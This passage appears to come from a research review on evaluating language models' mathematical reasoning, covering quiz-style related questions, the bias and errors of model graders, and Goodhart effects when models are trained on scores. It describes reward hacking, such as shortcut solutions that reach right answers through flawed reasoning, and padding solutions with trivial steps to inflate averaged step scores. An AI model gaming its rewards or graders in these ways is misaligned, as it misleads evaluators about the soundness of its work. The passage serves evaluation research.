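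Son and colleagues paid mathematicians to write 70 research-level problems, with up to two related questions each. Each problem came with its author's solution and nine model-written solutions, four correct and five incorrect. Reviewers checked both the final answers and the derivations. One problem reduces to counting certain sets called left cells, of which there are 11,504. In one incorrect solution, the model counted a different kind of object and got 170. The related question is to find the same quantity in another algebraic structure, where a model that copied this mistake would again count the wrong objects.

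The main comparison was with model judges, which read a solution and rate it from 1 to 10. The same four open models judged the solutions and answered the related questions, with 64 attempts in each role. The table gives three measures. "Top choice" is how often the highest-scoring solution was correct. "Pairs" is the chance that a correct solution scored above an incorrect one, with ties counting half. "Expert's solution" is how often the mathematician's own solution scored above the average incorrect one.

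| Model and method | Top choice | Pairs | Expert's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, judge | 67.2% | 71.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, related questions | 76.3% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, judge | 72.1% | 69.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, related questions | 74.6% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, judge | 62.6% | 69.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, related questions | 73.4% | 71.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, judge | 61.3% | 65.8% | 47.1% |
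| Qwen3-30B, related questions | 75.8% | 76.2% | 85.7% |

Choosing at random would give about 50% in the first two columns. With only 70 problems, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, the method did better than the judge on all three measures for all four models. It also did better than four reward models (models trained to score responses), although two of these had only one attempt each.

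The last column suggests that style influenced the judges. Mathematicians often write short solutions that leave routine steps to the reader, and two of the four judges preferred the average incorrect solution more than half the time. Son and colleagues also examined 112 incorrect solutions that GPT-OSS-120B, acting as a judge, rated above average but that scored below average on related questions. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need and 69% contained incorrect reasoning. They picked these cases because their method had got them right, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails.

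The method sometimes does worse than using the same model as a judge. With Qwen3-235B, only 52% of the correct model-written solutions scored above the average for their problem, compared with 90% when the model acted as judge. The method also needs related questions of the right difficulty. It can't separate good solutions from bad ones if the model can answer the questions without help, or if they are too hard even with a good solution. On a set of easier competition problems, the solution GPT-OSS-20B ranked highest was correct 93.5% of the time when it acted as judge and 85.6% of the time with related questions.

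Both approaches use extra questions, but a quiz tests what the model that wrote the solution can do, while Son and colleagues test what another reader can do with the text. Under their method, a model that copied a sound solution from its training data would get full marks, even if it could not answer any sub-questions about that solution. The method also needs no reference decomposition, so a solution loses no marks for taking an unusual route as long as the reader can follow it.

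It is still uncertain how well the method would detect a bad argument that reaches the right answer, because the main results don't separate such solutions from those with wrong final answers. In the eigenvalue problem, the false claim about identical pairs might lead a reader to the wrong count when the limit is 11.8, but to the right count for most other limits. Detecting the mistake would therefore depend on which related questions were asked.

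### Accurate averages from unreliable grades

Another way to save experts' time is to have a model grade proofs directly. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* compared an automatic proof grader's scores with experts' scores for 14 public models on IMO-Bench, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The correlation between the grader's and the experts' average scores for the models was 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones. For 170 internal systems on the harder problems, it was 0.87.

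These figures are much higher than the 0.51 for IMProofBench, but they describe averages over 30 proofs, not single proofs. In a separate test, models sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution or marking guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the same category as the experts for 54.0% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44.3%. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would match the experts around 25% of the time.

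The developers give two reasons for the difference. The automatic grader had reference solutions and guidelines, and averaging over 30 problems evens out individual mistakes. The effect of averaging can be surprisingly large. Suppose a grader misjudges one proof in five, whether the proof is sound or not. A model with a share *p* of sound proofs will on average receive a score of

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

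| Sound proofs | Average share graded as sound | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 74% | 20% |

The expected scores rise in a straight line with the true shares, so the correlation between them is 1, even though a fifth of the grades are wrong. In a real test with 30 proofs per model, chance would typically move each score by about 7 percentage points, which would lower the correlation slightly. The high correlation does not make the grades of individual proofs more reliable. For the weakest model, only 8 of every 26 proofs graded as sound would be sound.

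The correlation also depends on which models the developers include. On the harder problems, the experts scored most of the public models below 25% and a version of Gemini Deep Think at 65.7%. A grader can reach a high correlation by separating that model from the rest, even if it can't rank the weaker models correctly.

Similarly, a quiz that gives the wrong verdict on a fifth of the problems could still rank models almost perfectly. That may be enough for a leaderboard, but the quiz would be a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a particular proof.

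Even the ranking can be wrong if the grader's errors differ between models. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading with reference solutions and marking schemes, overrated its own proofs by an average of 1.42 points out of 7 but underrated o3's by 0.09. A bias of that size could reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Their grader based on o3 did not favour its own proofs.

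### Mistakes that model graders make

Model graders can make large errors even on school mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 exam answers by high-school students to 14 problems, and had models of varying ability write another 224 answers to the same problems in the style of students. Experts graded both sets, as did four model graders, which were given reference solutions and step-by-step marking schemes. The table shows how often each model's grade differed from the experts' grade by at least two points.

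| Grader | Students' answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

When a second person regraded 50 of the students' answers, the new marks matched the originals for 82% of them and never differed by two points. Unclear marking schemes therefore can't explain most of the models' mistakes.

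Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off. In 26 cases, the disagreement was about how serious an error was, and the model often gave partial credit for reasoning that the student had not written. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The other 18 involved skipped steps or an unusual layout. Telling the model to verify the answer before grading it raised the share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%.

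All four graders did better on answers written by language models than on students' answers, so the figures for students don't carry over directly to grading models. Mao and colleagues suggest this is because students' mistakes are more varied and less predictable. But even on the models' answers, the most accurate grader was off by two or more points about one time in eight.

Ma and colleagues also found that models grade weak work too generously when they have no reference solution or marking scheme. Without either, o3 overgraded proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. When it had both, and the median of five grades was used, its average error across all proofs was 0.93 points, and it graded too high about as often as too low. The proofs it overgraded often resembled the marking scheme but depended on a false claim. It sometimes graded too low because it counted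 one mistake twice or required unnecessary detail.

Reference answers can also distort a model's judgment of the argument. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in their physics solutions, first without the correct final answer and then with it. Knowing the answer raised the share of errors the models caught by 30 percentage points in solutions with wrong answers. In the 24 solutions that had a right answer but also an error, the share fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance.

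In a further experiment, seven of the models were told that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of these solutions in which the models reported an error fell by 66 points, to well below the share when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a model had previously found the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong, but when given the false answer, the models accepted 55% of those solutions. The strongest models were just as easy to mislead. Claude Fable 5 reported an error in 83% of these solutions without an answer, but in only 19% with the false one.

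The opposite deception also misled the models. When told that a wrong answer was the correct one, they reported errors in sound solutions 58 points more often than when given the true answer. In 83% of the newly rejected solutions, they placed the error at a step in the middle of the argument, although the reference labels showed no error there.

An evaluator who checks a quiz against a model grader should withhold the answer key from the grader in at least one version of the test. Otherwise both scores may depend on the same key. A wrong answer in the key could then make a sound solution fail the quiz and also lead the grader to report a fault that isn't there, and the evaluator would count the two mistakes as agreement.

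## Does the score keep its meaning once models are trained on it?

Quiz scores may correlate strongly with expert grades among models that weren't trained on the quiz, but the correlation may weaken or disappear once developers train models to score highly on it. A score can rise for several reasons, only one of which is better reasoning, and training or selecting for a high score encourages all of them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. Training on a score sometimes improves what the score is meant to measure, so the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is too strong.

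Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a formula for the case where the score is the share of right final answers. Let α be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, and ε the chance that an unsound solution still reaches the right answer. If sound solutions are always right, then

share of right answers = α + ε(1 − α)

Suppose training raises this share from 55% to 70%. It could have done so in two very different ways:

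| | Sound solutions (α) | Luck or shortcut rate (ε) | Right answers | Right answers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| After, with better reasoning | 67% | 10% | 70% | 95% |
| After, with more shortcuts | 50% | 40% | 70% | 71% |

Ye and colleagues treat ε as small, but training can increase it. A flawed solution with a right answer earns the same reward as a sound one, so training can reinforce whatever shortcut produced it. The score can then rise without sounder reasoning, which could not happen if ε stayed fixed. The formula also describes a quiz if "right answer" is replaced by "pass".

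### Three ways a quiz can lose its meaning

The questions may have been in the training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. If the dice quiz and its answers are on a website, the guessing model can learn 25/36 as easily as it learned 11/36, and it will pass the quiz without reasoning any better. Wang and colleagues concede that contamination may affect OracleLadder's scores, since its problems are public, but they argue that it matters less when an evaluator compares the same problems with and without help. That seems right for the effect of a roadmap, but less so for the composition gap, because a model that remembers an intermediate result from a published solution can pass a checkpoint it could not work out.

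Training can also teach a model the answers to sub-questions without teaching it to use them. More practice with calculations like 1 − 25/36 would make the adding model faster and more reliable on the quiz, but it would still add 1/6 and 1/6 on the parent problem.

Finally, developers choose among many versions of a model, and the version with the highest score has usually benefited from luck. Suppose ten versions would each pass 60% of quizzes in the long run, and a developer tests each on 100 quizzes. Chance moves each result by about 5 percentage points, so the best of the ten will typically score 67% or 68%, then about 60% on new quizzes.

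The same effect appears when evaluators select problems that a model has failed. Wang and colleagues kept 35 MATH500 problems because Qwen3-8B had failed each of them four times. The model then solved 16 of them at least once in eight new attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail four times in a row 66% of the time and succeed at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time, so this result could occur without any change in the model.

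### Rewarding checked statements about chess

The most detailed experiment on training with sub-tasks uses chess, where a program can check most of what a model writes about a position. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, to find the best move in chess puzzles.

They first trained both models on 10,000 artificial traces with a fixed layout. For each of three candidate moves, a trace records whether the move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, how good the resulting position is, how play would continue, and how likely the player is to win. It then gives the move with the highest chance of winning. Because the layout is fixed, a script can find each statement and check it against the rules or the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

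Each model was then trained with reinforcement learning on 50,000 puzzles. One version was rewarded only for its final move and for keeping to the answer format. The other was also rewarded for seven kinds of checked statement, including one on whether its chosen move was the one it had rated highest. The weight of each kind rose when the model did badly at it, so the model could not keep getting most of its reward from easy statements. Qwen3-8B learned to recognise checks within about 50 training steps, and the weight of that kind of statement soon fell from one seventh to the minimum of 5%.

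The table shows results on puzzles held back from training. The win estimate column gives the average error in the stated chance of winning, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the model chose the move it had rated highest.

| Model and reward | Best move found | Captures right | Checks right | Error in win estimate | Chose its top-rated move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layout training only | 21.2% | 39.9% | 65.1% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
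| Qwen3-8B, final move | 53.4% | 21.5% | 93.6% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move and statements | 53.6% | 61.5% | 98.8% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| Llama-8B, layout training only | 21.5% | 46.3% | 67.7% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| Llama-8B, final move | 54.1% | 12.0% | 44.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
| Llama-8B, move and statements | 54.5% | 52.3% | 99.6% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the final move more than doubled the share of best moves, but it roughly halved accuracy on captures in Qwen3-8B and cut it by three quarters in the Llama model. Qwen3-8B did get better at recognising checks. Rewarding the statements as well as the move improved every measure over layout training alone.

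It barely improved the choice of moves, though. The two versions of the Llama model found the best move equally often, although one described captures correctly 52% of the time and the other 12%. An evaluator who ranked them by their statements about captures would have seen a large difference in reasoning.

Kim and colleagues describe the effect of rewarding only the final move as a collapse in reasoning quality, but part of the effect may be that the models stopped writing things down. They found that these models often gave every move nearly the same chance of winning or left the estimates out, and their scoring treats a missing estimate as an error of 100 points. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the average error reached the full 100 points and the share of top-rated moves fell to zero, as we would expect if the model no longer wrote any estimates. A model that isn't rewarded for mentioning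 a capture may still be able to identify it. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by asking "What does this move capture?" in a separate conversation, but they scored only what the models wrote in their traces.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with school mathematics, using GSM8K and a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The share of right answers rose from 44.6% to 76.0% when training rewarded only the answer and to 76.3% when it also rewarded the trace. The share of solutions whose final answer matched the conclusion of the trace fell from 82.1% to 62.1% with answer-only rewards, but rose to 88.9% when the trace was rewarded too. Kim and colleagues also report that rewarding only answers made the arithmetic in the traces worse, but for this model the share of correct arithmetic rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%. It fell only in a version that had not been through reasoning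 training, from 66.9% to 61.8%.

### Two training runs on checkpoints

The chess models earned rewards for statements in their own traces. Wang and colleagues came closer to training on a quiz. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base and rewarded only one of them for checkpoints. Each run took 180 steps and used the same 2,000 mathematics problems, none of which were among the 354 test problems.

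The first row below shows the success rate of single attempts on 100 of the hardest MATH problems. The other rows show numbers of problems out of 354.

| | Before training | Parent answers rewarded | Parent and checkpoint answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard MATH problems | 45.4% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Solved without help | 76 | 106 | 96 |
| Solved only with the roadmap | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| Solved only with the roadmap and checkpoint answers | 26 | 14 | 22 |
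| Not solved | 202 | 184 | 189 |
| Passed every checkpoint | 306 | 296 | 314 |

The two runs made similar gains on hard MATH problems, at 20 and 18 points. But rewarding only parent answers nearly halved the number of problems that the model could solve only when given the checkpoint answers, while rewarding checkpoints too hardly reduced it. The run that also rewarded checkpoints ended with 18 more quiz passes than the other run and 10 fewer problems solved without help. We would expect this pattern if training had taught the model to answer sub-questions without teaching it to use them.

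However, the evidence for this is weak. When Wang and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384, the order reversed, and the run with checkpoint rewards solved more problems without help (88 against 79). The results also changed a lot during training. The run that rewarded only parent answers could solve 152 problems with or without help at the start, 129 thirty steps before the end, and 170 at the last step.

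The runs also differed in more than their rewards. The run with checkpoint rewards achieved almost the same gain as the other with half as many attempts to learn from (about 92,000 compared with 184,000). This doesn't show that checkpoint rewards are more efficient, because that run also started with a warm-up on worked checkpoint solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and used a different selection of problems. Any of these differences could have produced a gap of two points in either direction. So could chance, since there was only one run of each kind. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the comparison doesn't rank the two methods. Ranking them would take several runs of each, with the same preparation, problems and number of attempts.

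### Miracle steps and marking schemes

Rewarding only final answers can also reinforce solutions that reach the right answer by a bad argument. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for right answers only, and four annotators read its solutions to competition problems. They counted 131 cases of six types:

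| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check | Dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 | 34 |
| Coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct value after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
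| Irrelevant error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these types are more serious than others. A coincidence or a miracle step leaves no argument, while an argument with a missing check or an irrelevant error may be easy to repair. Missing checks and irrelevant errors together make up 49 of the 131 cases.

In one problem, a point had moved six times by the same three-part process, and the model had to find where it started. The model counted each part as a whole move, so it undid only two moves instead of six. Its answer was right by coincidence, because every two moves return the point to the same place. A sub-question about the point's position after five moves would have exposed the mistake, because the model had written (7, −1) instead of (7, 3).

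Mang and colleagues suspect that miracle steps come from memory. To test this, they had the model answer without writing any reasoning and took its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. On AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flawed solutions. This is consistent with contamination, but the model may also have narrowed down the answer by rough calculation, and they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

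Stronger models from 2025 made such mistakes too. On 32 problems chosen because the small model had solved them only by flawed reasoning, annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the problems were selected this way, the rates on ordinary problems should be lower.

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for right answers with a mark out of 10 for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, meant to be fair to any valid method, and marked example solutions. They trained a small model to imitate those marks and used its marks as the reward.

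On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts rose from about 58% with the old reward to 84% with the new one. Counting only right answers that Gemini also judged sound, the share rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and missing checks from 232 to 113, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute that rise to longer solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes.

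The 71% needs a large qualification because Mang and colleagues left out flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks, on the grounds that the reward could not have corrected them. Goodhart's law predicts that training on a marking scheme will produce this kind of solution. When Mang and colleagues tested the small marking model, about 18% of the right-answer solutions it gave 10 out of 10 were flawed.

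### Why not add up the step scores?

A marking scheme gives one mark for the whole solution. Developers can also use a process reward model, a model trained to score each step, and add its average score to the reward for a right answer. When Ye and colleagues tried this on three small models, all three ended up less accurate than with the reward for right answers alone. The models' responses kept getting longer and filled up with repetitive steps.

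Averaging the step scores makes the overall score easy to exploit. A solution with two good steps that score 0.9 and one bad step that scores 0.2 averages 0.67. Adding seven trivial steps that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.83 without fixing the bad step. Ye and colleagues also point out that developers usually train the scoring model before they start training the model it scores. As the second model changes, it writes solutions unlike any the scoring model has seen, so the scores become less reliable as training continues.

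They therefore used the step scores only to choose which solutions the model learns from. The model writes more solutions than it needs, and a program checks which ones reach the right answer. The method keeps the correct solutions with the highest average step scores, along with either a random selection of the incorrect ones or those with the lowest step scores. The reward still depends only on the final answer. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

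| Model | Right answers rewarded | Step scores added to the reward | Right answers filtered | Right and wrong answers filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Filtering the right answers helped all three models, though the 7B model gained less than one point. Filtering the wrong ones as well hurt the Llama model, perhaps because the scoring model was trained on Qwen's solutions and scored Llama's inaccurately.

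The filter is fairly crude. In 2,000 responses from the 7B model before training, Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with right answers. Discarding the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. About 18% of the remaining solutions were flawed. Filtering also still pushes the model to write steps that score well, since it learns from solutions that do, but this pressure is weaker than that from a direct reward.

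### Measures that the training did not reward

If training rewards a model for correct statements about captures, an increase in such statements shows only that the training worked. Evidence about reasoning has to come from something the training did not reward.

A side experiment by Kim and colleagues gives the clearest example of a proxy failing. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as a judge of its chess reasoning, then had two other models rate the reasoning from 1 to 5. GPT-4o gave it an average of 2.25, compared with 2.71 for a model rewarded only for its moves. Gemini 3 Flash gave them 2.65 and 2.71 respectively. By these ratings, training with the judge did not improve the reasoning and may have made it worse. Kim and colleagues noticed that the model had started to think out loud in an informal style, which GPT-4o-mini may have scored as careful reasoning.

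The same two judges gave 3.42 and 3.50 to the version trained on checked statements. These scores provide limited independent support, because the judges were told to give credit for specific evaluations and chances of winning, which the training had taught the model to write. They were also told not to check the numbers when rating relevance or completeness. One person rated 50 of the traces and largely agreed with a third judge, Claude Opus 4.6, but used the same four scales.

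A more informative experiment by Kim and colleagues altered the traces to change which move had the highest stated chance of winning. The version trained on checked statements then switched its move 94% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that had the same layout training but was rewarded only for its moves. The first version's answers therefore depended more on what it had written, unlike those of many of the models that Yu and colleagues trained on right answers alone. But the training had directly rewarded choosing the top-rated move, so this test isn't fully independent either.

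Their mathematics experiments are a cleaner test because they also include runs with each extra reward alone. Rewarding only the match between the trace and the final answer raised the share of correct arithmetic to 86.3%, compared with 65.8% with neither extra reward, even though arithmetic earned no reward in that run. This is the best evidence in these studies that training on one checkable part of the reasoning can improve another, but it comes from one very small model and school mathematics.

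For marking schemes, Mang and colleagues have labels from human annotators, which are independent of the marks used in training. The annotators found flawed solutions behind 152 of 403 right answers (38%) after training on final answers, and behind 153 of 457 (33%) after training on the schemes. This difference in percentages is small enough to be chance. The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, with four responses per question from each model. So the schemes seem to have helped the model solve more problems properly, but they did not reduce the number of flawed solutions, and the effect is much smaller than a 71% fall in miracle steps suggests.

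Ye and colleagues had Claude look for flaws in solutions that reached the right answer. Before training, it found flaws in 26% of them. After training, it found flaws in 8% of those from the model rewarded only for right answers and 6% of those from the model trained with filtering. The comparison is rough because the solutions before and after training came from different sets of problems, but it shows no sign that rewarding right answers made this model's arguments worse. Together with the missing statements in the chess traces, this result is a reason to doubt that such training always harms reasoning.

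Only Wang and colleagues asked the trained models sub-questions separately, as in a quiz, and their two runs can't show the effect of the checkpoint rewards. None of these studies trained models on a quiz under matched conditions and then had experts grade their solutions to new parent problems. That experiment would show whether passing the quiz indicates a sound solution as often after training as before.
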